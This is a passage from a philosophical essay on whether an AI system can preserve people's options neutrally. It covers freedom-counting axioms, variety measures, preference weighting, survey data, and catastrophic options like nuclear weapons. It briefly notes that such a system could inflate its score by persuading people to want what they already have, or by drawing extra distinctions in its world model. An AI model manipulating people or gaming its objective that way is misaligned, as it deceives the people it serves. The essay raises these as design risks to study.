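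*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) finds the same thing in Heitzig and Potham's formula. If a person's goal is equally likely to be any of the N goals in the set, their power equals log₂ N plus the logarithm of the probability that they succeed. Here, a person with capability C for a goal succeeds at it with probability C^ζ. The formula therefore builds in the assumption that people are equally likely to have any goal in the set.

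When every goal on a list gets an equal chance, the results depend on how the list divides the goals up. With three goals in the village, the chance that a person wants to go by bus is one in three. With 1,000 coloured buses on the list, it is 99.8%, though nobody has learned anything new about the villagers. The railway looks worthless because the formula now assumes that each villager almost certainly wants a bus. A designer who wanted to avoid taking a view about people's goals has therefore taken an extreme one.

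### Measures of variety

If counting fails because it ignores how similar options are, the obvious repair is to include similarity. In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu themselves proposed counting kinds of options instead of single options. Someone first specifies which pairs of options are similar. We then sort the menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to one another, and count the groups. The thousand buses become one group, and the village again has three ways out.

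This works as long as people agree on the list, as they would for bus colours. But suppose that a town has ten butchers, one of them kosher, and the list treats butchers as similar. Closing the kosher shop then counts as no loss, since the group "butcher" survives, but the town's observant Jews have lost their only local source of meat. The two kinds of meat are almost identical physically, and whether the shops are the same option depends on whether one thinks that Jewish dietary law matters. Similarly, many same-sex couples in civil partnerships had nearly the same legal rights as married couples but argued hard that partnership was not the same thing as marriage, and their opponents agreed that the two were different. Grouping options in cases like these requires a contested judgement, and these are the cases where people want the system to be neutral.

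Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) ranks menus by range, meaning how widely the options are spread. If jobs are compared by weekly hours, a menu with a 10-hour job and a 60-hour job has a wider range than one with jobs of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 hours, although the second has more jobs. The paper also gives ways to settle conflicts between range and number. A system that preserved only range could close every job between 10 and 60 hours, which would suit only people who prefer the extremes. Someone also has to choose which characteristics to compare. If colour is one of them, adding a bus that differs only in colour widens the range.

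Measuring the distances between options distinguishes them more finely than sorting them into groups, but designers need more information to do it. It is easy to agree that a chimpanzee differs from a bee more than a trout differs from a salmon, but hard to say whether it differs twice as much. Problems remain even when the distances are given. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, looked for a ranking that takes account of variety without using anyone's preferences. He examined several ways of measuring distance and found that each led to an impossibility result, a proof that no ranking can meet all the required conditions at once.

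Cote describes one of these results. Take a menu and consider adding one of two new options. It seems natural that the better addition is the one that differs more from whatever it most resembles on the menu already. With four or more possible options, no consistent ranking can always follow this rule. Jobs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours are enough to show the clash:

- Compare {10, 20, 30} with {20, 30, 40}. They share the 20- and 30-hour jobs. The first menu adds a job 10 hours from its nearest neighbour, and so does the second. They tie.
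- Compare {20, 30, 40} with {10, 20, 40}. They share the 20- and 40-hour jobs. Each adds a job 10 hours from its nearest neighbour, so they tie as well.
- It follows that {10, 20, 30} ties with {10, 20, 40}. But these share the 10- and 20-hour jobs, and the second adds a job 20 hours from its nearest neighbour while the first adds one only 10 hours away. By the rule, the second menu wins.

The rule gives no contradiction for some sets of options, such as jobs of 10, 30, 40 and 80 hours. But a system that has to deal with whatever options people happen to have can't rely on getting such a set. Any score that assigns a number to each menu will be consistent, so it must break the natural rule in some cases. Designers could still preserve options by picking a score that rarely breaks the rule. But given van Hees's results, we can't expect careful thought about variety to lead to one correct measure,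 as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms lead to counting. There are many measures, they disagree, and choosing between them requires something other than logic.

### Carter's attempt to measure freedom physically

The philosopher Ian Carter wanted a measure that involves no judgement about which options resemble each other or matter. Cote, who disagrees with him, explains how it works. Carter starts from a ratio proposed by Hillel Steiner:

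freedom = F / (F + U)

F is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from performing, and U is the number that others do prevent. Using the ratio requires counting actions, which again raises the question of what counts as one action. A driver who puts an arm out of the window has also signalled a turn, and perhaps annoyed a cyclist, so a single movement seems to contain any number of actions. Carter follows Donald Davidson, who held that these are several descriptions of one action, the movement of the arm. Carter also divides space and time into a grid of small units, which makes the number of possible movements finite.

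Counting movements alone would leave out most of what people care about, so Carter weights each movement by the region of space and time that its foreseeable effects occupy. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another can't, the first has extra freedom in proportion to the size of the avalanche. Where the effects of two actions overlap, he counts the shared part only once. For example, a bullet follows the same path whether someone fires the gun with the left hand or the right, so he counts that path once.

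Carter bases his best reply to an old objection on that last rule. Philosophers such as Charles Taylor hold that an option adds to a person's freedom in proportion to the purposes it lets them pursue. A new option must then be significantly different from the old ones to add much, and what counts as significant depends on what people value. If so, a measure without values cannot register variety, which plainly matters. Carter answers that variety shows up as physical differences. A shopper who can choose from 21 brands of detergent is hardly freer than one with 7, because all the brands lead to nearly the same events. Similarly, a red car adds little for someone who has a blue one, because both cover the same roads, while a train adds more because it goes somewhere else. This gives the intuitive answer in each case without any opinion about detergent or transport.

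Cote's counterexamples show that the match between overlap and similarity is partly coincidental. In an Italian town where every affordable restaurant serves pizza or pasta, the pizzerias are on different streets, so the acts of eating in them overlap very little. Eating at a Thai restaurant and eating at the Korean one next door may overlap more. Carter's measure can therefore assign as much variety to the town of pizzerias as to a city with a dozen cuisines. Very different activities can also be physically almost the same. Someone at a computer can watch a film, mark essays, play chess or read about the history of hubcaps, all while sitting in one chair as a few circuits change state.

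A defender could reply that the second city offers more valuable choices rather than more freedom. That may be a good answer about the meaning of the word "freedom". It is not much help to an AI system, which would be preserving a quantity that leaves out much of the reason to preserve anything. (Whether freedom has a value apart from the value of particular options is a separate dispute, and it bears on how to weight them.)

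The measure also favours some ways of life. A person who can move earth with a bulldozer commands a larger region of space than one who can pray, compose or prove theorems. A system that preserved physical extent would therefore have a strong reason to protect quarrying rights and little reason to keep a monastery open. Its designers might have no opinion about monasteries, so the measure would have neutrality of justification, but it would still disadvantage the monks.

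The formula can't be derived from physics either. Steiner justifies the ratio by saying that freedom should rise with F and fall with U, but Cote points out that other formulas, such as F − U, also meet these conditions. Suppose one person is free to do 10 things and prevented from doing 1, while another is free to do 1,000 and prevented from doing 200. Steiner's ratio gives the first person the higher score, 0.91 to 0.83, while F − U gives the second the higher score, 800 to 9. Matthew Kramer proposed squaring the top of the ratio, which also favours the second person. His reason, that what people can do should matter more than what others stop them from doing, is a good one, but it is a value judgement.

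### The grain of an AI's world model

An AI system that preserves options would find them in its world model, its internal description of the states the world can be in and how one leads to another. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham focus on aspects of power that a robot can robustly infer from the structure of this model. This avoids much of the guesswork about what things mean to people, but the structure already depends on a decision about how finely to divide the world into states.

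Grain also affects the separate list of goals. An appendix to their 2026 paper suggests removing the list and counting every possible state as a possible goal. This would be an improvement, because nobody could pad the list with variations on a favourite goal. But the number of goals would then depend on the number of states, so the grain of the model would determine it instead of the list. The problem in the last row of the table is a particular risk here, because if every goal is a single, fully described state, "get to the city by bus, whatever the colour" is no longer one of the goals.

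Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the danger. They call for independent teams to attack the whole approach, and they name the training of the world model, its level of granularity and the choice of goals as possible sources of faults. They also worry about "convenient" but inaccurate models that lead to wishful thinking. This could happen if the process that shapes the model also benefits from a high score, because the easiest way to raise the score is to draw more distinctions between things people can already do.

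Designers could set the grain by hand. Cote gives the example of free speech, where we often don't care how many sentences people can utter, only whether they can criticise the government. A ban on criticism would leave people with an almost endless supply of other things to say, so a system that counted sentences would register little loss. If the options were instead "can criticise the government" and "cannot", the ban would close one of the most important ones. Cote grants that choosing the features we find relevant is clearly value-laden. He thinks this shouldn't trouble us much, because the axioms don't force anyone to describe options that way and would work equally well with Carter's physical units. That defends the axioms but doesn't help designers, who have to use some description.

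If training instead determines how finely options are divided, no person makes that judgement, but the results can be just as uneven. A learned model will probably draw its finest distinctions where it has the most data or where they help it most with its task. It might distinguish hundreds of software jobs but have a single state for reindeer herding. If reindeer herding disappeared, a system using that model would count the loss as one option out of hundreds, even though the herders would lose nearly everything.

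The people concerned could also decide what counts as a separate option, with two things counting as one when nobody minds which of them they get. In a large population, though, somebody will care about almost any difference, including the colour of buses, so hardly anything would merge and the thousand buses would again count as separate options. Designers could instead require that some minimum share of people care. With a 5% threshold, a kosher butcher would not count as a separate option from other butchers in any town where fewer than one person in twenty keeps kosher. A threshold low enough to count the butcher separately would also count many shades of bus separately. Whatever the threshold, the system would have to find out what people care about, so it would no longer be goal-agnostic.

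## Weighing trivial options against momentous ones

Designers who had settled how to divide the world into options would still have to decide how much each one matters. Counting options gives them all the same weight. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor argued that this gets freedom wrong. Albania had banned religion, but Britain had far more traffic lights. A commuter who meets ten red lights a day stops 3,650 times a year, while a weekly churchgoer attends only 52 times, so by a count of restricted acts Albania could be the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd because religion, unlike a short wait at a junction, is central to how many people understand their lives.

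A defender of counting could answer that governments that ban worship usually also search houses, seize books and arrest priests, so a full count of everything Albanians couldn't do might be large enough to give the right answer. This reply works less well for an AI system, which might close religious options without doing any of those things. A system that allocated land could let the last chapel in a town become a warehouse, which would reduce the count of available options by only one.

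Most people, including many who never pray, would want the chapel to count for more than a parking space. But that extra weight needs a justification, and even Taylor's example would not persuade everyone. An atheist who considered only her own choices would lose nothing from a ban on worship and might enjoy the clear roads.

### Freedom to do one thing and freedom in general

Carter (1995), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, distinguishes being free to do a particular thing, such as attend a mosque, from having a certain amount of freedom overall. He draws a related distinction between a freedom's specific value, which is the value of being able to do that particular thing, and its non-specific value, which is its value simply as freedom, whatever it is freedom to do. Carter can agree with Taylor that the freedom to worship has far more specific value than the freedom to drive through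 a junction, and still hold that the total amount of freedom, which his physical measure was meant to capture, matters as well.

Non-specific value would help anyone who wants option preservation to be neutral, because it would give a reason to keep options open without judging any of them. Philosophers have defended it in several ways, including the argument from agency, which Costella (2023) describes in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*. A person who could not have done anything else has not turned anything down, so what she does expresses little about her. On this argument, the options she rejects have some value to her because she can reject them.

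*The importance of liberty is not in its value* argues that non-specific value doesn't exist. It holds that some actions are valuable only if people do them freely, but that freedom adds no value of its own. Prayer at gunpoint, for instance, is worth little as prayer. Freedom then matters a great deal, but only because of what people do with it, and nobody loses anything when an option that no one has reason to take disappears. If this is right, a system that preserves options needs a way to identify which ones are worth taking.

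Even if non-specific value exists, relying on it is not value-neutral. Some religious traditions hold that the chance to sin is worth nothing, or is a danger that a good society removes. To them, the claim that more choice is better, other things equal, is a contested view of the good.

Shnayderman (2019), in *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation*, defends a hybrid view, the partly evaluative approach, on which a person's freedom depends partly on the specific value of what she can and cannot do and partly on its physical extent. Closing a chapel would then reduce freedom by more than its floor area suggests. Critics object that a measure of freedom should capture non-specific value, and that this one can't because it refers to specific value. Shnayderman answers that measures of much more ordinary things involve similar evaluations. For example, people measure food in calories rather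 than by how full it makes them. He thinks this is probably because wealthy Western societies worry more about obesity than about hunger.

His reply is a good defence of the hybrid as a measure of freedom, but he concedes that the measure depends on what people care about. Designers of a hybrid would also have to choose how to combine its two parts. Foster describes three ways of combining the number of options with the quality of the best one. Suppose a person prefers x to y and y to z. A rule that puts quality first ranks {x} above {y, z}, and a rule that puts number first ranks {y, z} above {x}. A third rule ranks two menus only when number and quality agree, so it cannot rank these two.

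### What the person wants

The economist Amartya Sen argued that the freedom a menu offers depends on the value of the options on it, and the most obvious source of those values is the person's own preferences. In the simplest version, which economists call indirect utility, a menu is worth as much as the option she likes best. On this measure, Jill, the graduate who wants to be a civil engineer, has less freedom in a society where she can only be a teacher than in one where she can only be an engineer, which seems right. But she has as much freedom in a society where she can only be an engineer as in one that offers her every career.

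Sen's richer rule also gives weight to the options a person doesn't choose. As Foster describes it, the rule compares the best option on one menu with the best on the other, the second-best with the second-best, and so on. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if it does at least as well at every step. The rule leaves some pairs unranked, such as {x} and {y, z} above, because the first menu has the better best option but no second option. With five options in strict order of preference, about 15% of comparisons give no ranking.

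Both rules have trouble with preferences that adapt to a limited set of options. Costella gives the example of Bob, who prefers being a doctor to being a farmer. A new government bans every university that teaches medicine, and Bob adapts and comes to prefer farming. By indirect utility, he was worse off just after the ban but is now as free as before, because he can again have his favourite career. Hardly any political philosopher would accept that conclusion.

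If an AI system regularly updates the weights it gives to options based on what people currently want, any option it closes will tend to lose weight, and the recorded loss will shrink as people adjust. The system could also reach a high score by persuading people to want what they already have. Freezing everyone's weights at the start would prevent this, but it would also ignore what people later learn. A man who grew up wanting to be a soldier and now prefers nursing may have adapted to a shortage of army posts or may have come to see war differently, and his current preferences would look the same in both cases.

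Costella tries to solve the problem without giving up people's actual preferences. She asks when an extra option helps a person express herself, and she gives three conditions:

- The person can compare the option with her favourite, all things considered.
- She isn't indifferent between the two. Someone happy to toss a coin between espresso and americano says nothing about herself by picking one.
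- At least one of the things she cares about counts in favour of the option. Being beaten to death fails this test for Bob, because nothing he values would recommend it over a good life.

Bob can still meet these conditions after he adapts. He now prefers farming, but if he also cares about healing people, that gives him a reason to choose medicine. A menu that includes medicine then offers him more, so the ban still counts as a loss. If he has adapted so thoroughly that nothing he cares about gives him such a reason, the third condition fails and the ban no longer counts as a loss.

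Costella also considers Chris, who ranks steak below noodles on every value he has but might still want steak on the menu so that he can refuse it. She replies that this matters to him only because other people want steak, and that it would not matter in a society without meat-eaters. Some options therefore have value to a person who will never take them, and how much value they have depends on what other people want. She acknowledges that this self-expressive value cannot be measured in a value-neutral way, because it depends on what each person cares about.

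### What a reasonable person might want

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982 that options should be weighted according to the preferences it would be reasonable for someone to have. Pattanaik and Xu adopted this idea in 1998, eight years after their counting theorem. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that people can reasonably prefer a good apple to a good orange, or the reverse, but nobody reasonably prefers a rotten apple to a good one. Adding the orange to a menu that already has the good apple therefore increases freedom, while adding the rotten apple does not. This approach also handles Bob's case, since wanting to be a doctor is reasonable whether or not he still wants to be one.

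Someone then has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Costella lists several possible standards: an objective theory of reasonableness, the preferences a person might come to have, the preferences of her social group, or those held by some share of society. These standards conflict. If Bob comes from a community where everyone farms, the group standard may give medicine no weight. The standard based on a share of society needs a threshold, which causes the same problem as in the kosher butcher case. People don't agree on an objective theory, and the disputed cases are the ones where neutrality matters most. For example, some people think refusing a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds is deeply reasonable, while others think it is plainly not.

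Constanze Binder proposed in 2019 that each person's own values should settle which options matter more. If someone ranks coffee differently as an Italian than as a scholar, either ranking is reasonable for her. A ranking is unreasonable only if it contradicts a preference that all her identities share. This takes less of a stand on what is good. Costella objects that people often do not know how their options rank under each of their values, and that outsiders would struggle to find out. A system that lived alongside someone for years might learn this, but it would have to know her very well, which is the opposite of Heitzig and Potham's goal-agnostic approach.

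The idea also answers only half of Taylor's objection. The test removes worthless options but doesn't separate trivial options from momentous ones. Reasonable people can want to worship, and they can want to get home without stopping at lights, so both options pass. A system that then counts the options that pass gives both the same weight.

### What someone might want later

David Kreps showed in 1979 how a person could value options she may never take, without valuing choice for its own sake. She picks a menu now and an option from it later, but doesn't yet know what she will want then. Extra options are a kind of insurance against that uncertainty, as preserving the sequoias is in Weisbrod's example for people who might visit one day.

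Foster illustrates this with Kamala, who likes Bollywood films. On some evenings she wants dancing and no fights, and on others she wants fights and no dancing. One film, w, is worth 5 to her in a dancing mood and −5 in a fighting mood. Another, z, is worth −3 and 3. A third, y, has an even mixture and is worth 0 either way. Kamala will know her mood before she chooses the film, but not before she chooses the menu. Arrow's measure, which he proposed in 1995, scores menus in such cases like this:

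score of a menu = Σ p × (value of the best option on the menu)

The sum runs over all the preferences she might turn out to have, and p is the probability of each one. If both moods are equally likely, the menu {w, z} scores half of 5 plus half of 3, or 4. Adding y leaves the score at 4 because she would not pick y in either mood. The menu {w, y} scores half of 5 plus half of 0, or 2.5.

This argument depends on when Kamala learns her mood. If she learns it before choosing the menu, only her favourite film counts. If she learns it only after choosing the film, she can't use the variety, and the safe film y becomes attractive. So the argument supports keeping options open only while people can still act on what they find out.

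The example also shows that any list of possible preferences can leave out one that matters later. A system using only these two moods would count removing film y as no loss. If Kamala later developed a taste for a little of everything, the film she wanted would be gone. A system planning for people in a hundred years would probably have a list that omits some of their preferences, and it would give no weight to options valued only under the missing ones.

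### Counting as a bet about values

Foster shows that Arrow's measure ranks menus exactly as counting their options does if every order of preference is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it beats or equals, itself included. With three options in all, a menu of one is worth 3, 2 or 1 with equal chances, for an average of 2. A menu of two is worth 2.67 on average, and a menu of all three is worth 3.

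The agreement covers only how menus are ranked. If there are n options in all, a menu with k of them scores k(n + 1)/(k + 1). When n is 100, going from one option to two raises the score from 50.5 to 67.3, while going from ten to eleven raises it from 91.8 to 92.6. Under plain counting, both steps add one. The size of these gains makes no difference to someone choosing between two menus for herself, but it would matter a great deal to a system deciding whose options to protect.

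A simpler scoring rule shows the same thing. Suppose a town can keep either a market and a cinema (x and y) or a chapel (z), and a system scores each menu by the chance that it contains whatever a resident turns out to want most:

| Chances that x, y and z are the favourite | Score of {x, y} | Score of {z} |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the system ranks menus by how many options they contain. It does this whenever all the options are equally likely to be the favourite, because a menu of k out of n options then scores k/n. In the second row, the chapel alone scores higher than the other two options together. Each option's weight is its chance of being the favourite, and counting options is the case where all these chances are equal.

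Counting options amounts to adopting one particular prior (the probabilities someone starts with before looking at the evidence) over their values. It is a strange prior for anyone who knows something about what people want, though it may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the options. Foster accepts this but adds that information about preferences is usually available. He calls the assumption that we cannot tell which options are more desirable "untenable".

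The chance of being the favourite does not capture everything Taylor had in mind, either. If 10% of residents want the chapel most and 45% each want the market and the cinema, the market and cinema together score 0.9 and the chapel 0.1. But if losing the chance to worship is 20 times as bad as losing a night at the cinema, the chapel scores 0.1 × 20, or 2, which is the highest. Arrow's measure can include this through the value attached to each option, but it is hard to say where the 20 comes from. People's choices can show which option each of them prefers and how much of something else they would give up for it, but choices alone can't show how one person's loss compares with another's. Foster notes that needing agreement on both the values and the probabilities can be a drawback in practice.

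One way to avoid choosing a prior is to act only when every prior gives the same answer. In Foster's analysis of this rule, one menu offers at least as much as another only if, for each preference a person might have, its best option is at least as good as the other's best. If we allow every logically possible order of preference, this happens only when the first menu contains everything on the second. A system using this rule would count closing the chapel without replacing it as a loss, but the rule wouldn't settle whether to swap the chapel for a market and a cinema, or a valley for a dam.

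The rule can rank more menus when the list of possible preferences is shorter. In an example Foster bases on Sen, everyone agrees that three options (great, terrific and wonderful) are better than three others (bad, awful and dismal). Any menu with at least one option from the first group then ranks above any menu without one. Agreement like this would let a system ignore rotten apples, but people do not agree this way about chapels and cinemas.

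### How people in ten countries rank menus

Designers could also ask people how they compare menus. In March 2021, Ferreira and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries across Asia, Europe and the Americas, with samples matched to each country's population by age and gender. Participants read about two identical men who each needed a low-risk operation and four days' recovery in hospital. Each man's insurance plan offered one to three hospitals, each with separate scores for staff and comfort. Over 15 comparisons, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered.

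The answers to the first and last questions were very different:

| Smaller menu | Larger menu | Larger menu gives more freedom | Larger menu is the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good hospitals | The same two and a third almost like them | 73% | 52% |
| Two good hospitals | The same two and a very bad one | 55% | 25% |
| One very good hospital | Three much worse ones | 69% | 16% |

The researchers then matched each participant to whichever of 23 rules best fitted their answers. When judging freedom, 68% followed a rule based mainly on the size of the menu, including 38% who followed pure counting. Another 11% followed rules based on the best option, and 3% followed rules based on reasonable preferences. When judging which plan was better, 16% followed size-based rules and 37% followed rules based on the best option, while the rest were spread widely across the other rules. The pattern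 was similar in every country, although the share using size-based rules for freedom ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal.

People's use of the word "freedom" seems to largely fit Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. When a third hospital almost identical to the first two was added, 73% of participants said freedom increased, nearly as many as the 75% who said so when the third hospital was noticeably different. This goes against the usual intuition about red and blue buses, though two hospitals with similar scores are still different places. Participants agreed less on whether everyone with a single option is equally free. When one man could use only a good hospital and the other only a mediocre one, 55% said they had the same freedom and 42% said the first man had more.

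But the same people didn't think the freer plan was always better. A system that preserved freedom in the ordinary sense would preserve something most of them were willing to trade for quality.

Ferreira and colleagues also looked for signs that people value freedom in itself. When a participant thought one menu gave more freedom but its best hospital was no better than the other menu's, the participant still judged the freer menu to be the better plan 48% of the time. Among participants who faced such a case, 85% did this at least once, but the 48% figure is better evidence because a typical participant had about seven chances and anyone can make one careless choice. The researchers argue that mistakes would be more likely to hide this pattern than to create it. When the freer menu's best hospital was worse, participants still preferred that menu 27% of the time.

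This is reasonable evidence that many people in very different countries believe in something like non-specific value, though it doesn't show that everyone does. The survey also has limits that matter for AI. Participants judged imaginary plans for other people, and they were always asked which plan was better last, after they had been thinking about freedom. Every option was a hospital, so nobody had to weigh a hospital against a church, and the survey can't provide weights for Taylor's case.

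### Letting the system learn the weights

An AI system might learn how much weight to give each option from large amounts of data, including what people choose, buy, write and say. It would then do most of what an ordinary preference-learner does, which is to estimate what people want and help them get it. The difference is that an option-preserving system would leave the final choice to the person.

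That difference becomes less important as the system's predictions improve. Suppose the system in the town example learns enough to put the chances for market, cinema and chapel at 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. Keeping all three options scores 1 and keeping only the chapel scores 0.98, so the system will close the market and the cinema if that saves something worth more than 0.02. When it is certain, the score reduces to indirect utility, and a menu with only the right option scores as high as the full menu. For a single person, the other two options are insurance against a 2% chance of error, but in a town of 1,000 the same figures could mean that 20 people want the market or the cinema.

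Designers could prevent this in at least two ways, each requiring a judgement that data can't settle. First, they could have the system stay uncertain about what people will want in the distant future, however well it predicts what they want today. This is sensible, since nobody has data on the wishes of people who will be born in 2150. But someone has to decide how uncertain the system should be, and the wider the range of values it considers possible, the closer its weighting comes to simply counting options.

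Designers could also give choice some value of its own, so that the market and the cinema would earn points even if nobody was expected to use them. The survey suggests that many people would approve. If the system learned this value from people as well, it would be a preference-learner that had found that people like having options. It would keep options open for those who like them, and it would help a community limit its children's choices if the community wanted that. If designers instead fixed the value in advance for everyone, the system would preserve options even for people who didn't want them, because the designers think choice is good.

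## Whether the capacity for catastrophe must be kept open

A nuclear bomb gives a country an option it wouldn't otherwise have, and destroying the bomb along with every means of making another would close that option. If every option counts, a system that preserves options has a reason to protect the bomb. Under Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, adding an option to a menu always adds freedom, whatever the option is. The penalties for robots' side effects also protect dangerous options. A robot that burned the last sample of a deadly virus would be penalized for making every state that contains the virus unreachable.

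Almost everyone who favours option preservation wants an exception for mass killing. The exception doesn't make the goal any less neutral if it follows from the goal itself, but if designers add it because they think mass killing is wrong, they have made a value judgement. Hardly anybody would object to that judgement, but the designers would then have to say which other options are bad enough to close.

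### What a catastrophe would close

The usual reply is that a catastrophe would close far more options than the weapon adds. A system could therefore get rid of the weapon to preserve options, without any view on whether murder is wrong.

A small model shows how far this reply goes. Suppose people have n ordinary options with equal weights, which gives them log₂ n bits of power each year, and the weapon adds one more. While the weapon exists, there is a probability p each year of a catastrophe that leaves nobody with any options ever again. The system's yearly discount factor is g. Then:

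value of closing the weapon = log₂(n) / (1 − g)

value of keeping the weapon = log₂(n + 1) / (1 − g(1 − p))

With 1,024 ordinary options and g = 0.99, people have 10 bits a year, and the weapon adds about 0.0014 bits. The table gives the yearly risk above which closing off the weapon scores better.

| Case | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|
| The weapon is one extra option, g = 0.99 | 1.4 in a million |
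| The weapon also secures 99 other options, g = 0.99 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| The weapon is one extra option, g = 0.5 | 1.4 in 10,000 |

In the first case, the system should close off the weapon even if it expects only one catastrophe in 700,000 years, so the usual reply works well against a device that only kills. The reply is about a hundred times weaker if people rely on the weapon for other things, because closing it off then removes 100 options instead of one. It is also about a hundred times weaker if the system gives much less weight to later options, because most of the options that a catastrophe would destroy are in the future.

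These differences matter at realistic levels of risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, or roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. The annual figure is seven times the first break-even figure and about a fourteenth of each of the other two. Two AI systems could both accept his estimate and still disagree about nuclear weapons because one was more patient.

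Here too, the case for keeping the bomb grows stronger as the model describes the options in finer detail. If the model lists each of 100 cities that the bomb could destroy as a separate option, the bomb adds 100 options and the break-even risk rises to 1.4 in 10,000, although the bomb secures nothing.

The reply also needs a formula that gives extinction a bad score, and not every formula does. In Heitzig and Potham's objective, every period adds a penalty, which is smaller when people have more power, and the system tries to keep the discounted sum of penalties low. With the exponents in the formula set to 1, a living person with 10 bits of power adds about 0.001 per period, while a dead person whom the model still counts has about 0 bits and adds 1. If the model keeps counting the dead, extinction is about a thousand times worse than ordinary life in every period. But if the model treats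 extinction as the end of events, the penalty of 1 is added only once, while the living would have kept adding 0.001 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and a long enough future, the penalties add up to 9.8 for ordinary life and 1 for extinction, so the system would prefer extinction. Designers can avoid this by deliberately making the penalties continue after everyone has died.

Designers could also make safety a separate goal, as Forethought does in its list for viatopia, which includes both very low catastrophic risk and optionality. They would then have to choose how much weight the system gives to safety relative to preserving options.

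### When other options depend on the weapon

The second row of the table could stand for deterrence. A small country with a bomb may be able to hold its own elections and choose its own allies because a stronger neighbour doesn't dare to invade. If it gave up the bomb, its citizens could lose these choices. But while it keeps the bomb, the neighbour's citizens live with the chance of being bombed.

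Deterrence also affects the risk. The model assumes that giving up the weapon removes the danger, but that is true only if everybody disarms. If a country faces a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000 with its bomb and 1 in 10,000 without it, the argument that catastrophe destroys all later options favours keeping the bomb.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes how much the stability of nuclear deterrence depends on technology. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers could be fairly sure of retaliating after an attack. Before that, American plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Submarines made retaliation more certain because an attacker had almost no hope of finding them all. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Each side would then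 have a reason to strike first, although the bombs had not changed.

A system that kept the option of a nuclear bomb open because the bomb protected people's other options would have to reverse its decision when somebody built a better sensor. It would also have to judge how dangerous deterrence is, and scholars still dispute whether the world survived the Cold War largely through luck.

### Giving people the means to do harm

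Heitzig and Potham discuss a smaller version of the problem, in which a system can give someone the means to harm themselves. Having the means increases the person's power for a while, but using them may reduce it later. They expect the system to provide the means only if it estimates that the person will most probably not come to harm. They expect it to be even less likely to provide the means to harm others, because it gives priority to people with little power. They have not analysed either hypothesis formally.

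Their answer requires the system to give weight to future outcomes, since a discount factor of 0 would exclude the later harm. The system must also predict what the person will do, which is difficult because it has no estimate of anyone's actual goals. When their formula calculates one person's power, it averages other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. If the list has 1,024 equally weighted goals and one of them is mass murder, the system will predict that about one person in 1,024 will attempt it, or nearly 8 million people in a world of 8 billion. That prediction would lead it to restrict access even to ordinary objects such as kitchen knives.

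Designers could take mass murder off the list. The system would then expect nobody to attempt it, and would see little danger in selling anthrax. To judge that danger sensibly, the system needs to estimate how many people actually want to kill, which requires some knowledge of people's goals.

### Harms that leave people's options intact

An interrogator tortures a prisoner for an hour and releases him without lasting injury. The prisoner can still do everything he could have done before, only an hour later. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year and ζ = 2, delaying all his goals by an hour lowers his power by about 0.00003 bits. If the interrogator has 1,024 other options, being able to torture adds about 0.0014 bits to his power. Before any extra weight is given to less powerful people, the score is higher if the interrogator keeps that ability.

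Domination raises a similar problem. Suppose one family owns every house in a valley and could evict anyone who displeased it, but is kind and never does. A system that estimates the villagers' options by predicting how other people will behave will judge those options almost undiminished. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that these villagers are unfree because they live at the family's mercy.

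Designers can repair both cases by adding "not being in pain" and "not depending on anyone's goodwill" to the list of goals, with enough weight to matter. That would be sensible, but counting options gives a very poor reason to prevent torture, even though it gives a good reason to prevent extinction, so the weight would come from a belief that pain and subjection are bad.

### What a ban would close

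In the model, a ban has no downsides. Bostrom's paper is mostly about how large the downsides of a ban might be. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed), and so far none has been black (a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it). Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

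Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his scenario, governments might close physics departments, but expelled students would work out the reason, and some would talk. Governments might also confiscate glass, but fragments would lie around for years. In what he calls the optimistic version, Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed and that the survivors would live under constant police raids and networks of informers.

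Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in fundamental ways. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something illegal, the world cannot reliably solve its worst problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

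Milder remedies don't help much against the apocalyptic residual. Even the certainty of punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the next dangerous invention could need only a handful of them to cause a catastrophe. He concludes that only extremely effective policing, and in some cases strong global governance as well, would give general protection.

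In his example of such policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, a computer interprets the recordings in real time, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world could be monitored constantly for less than 1% of its output.

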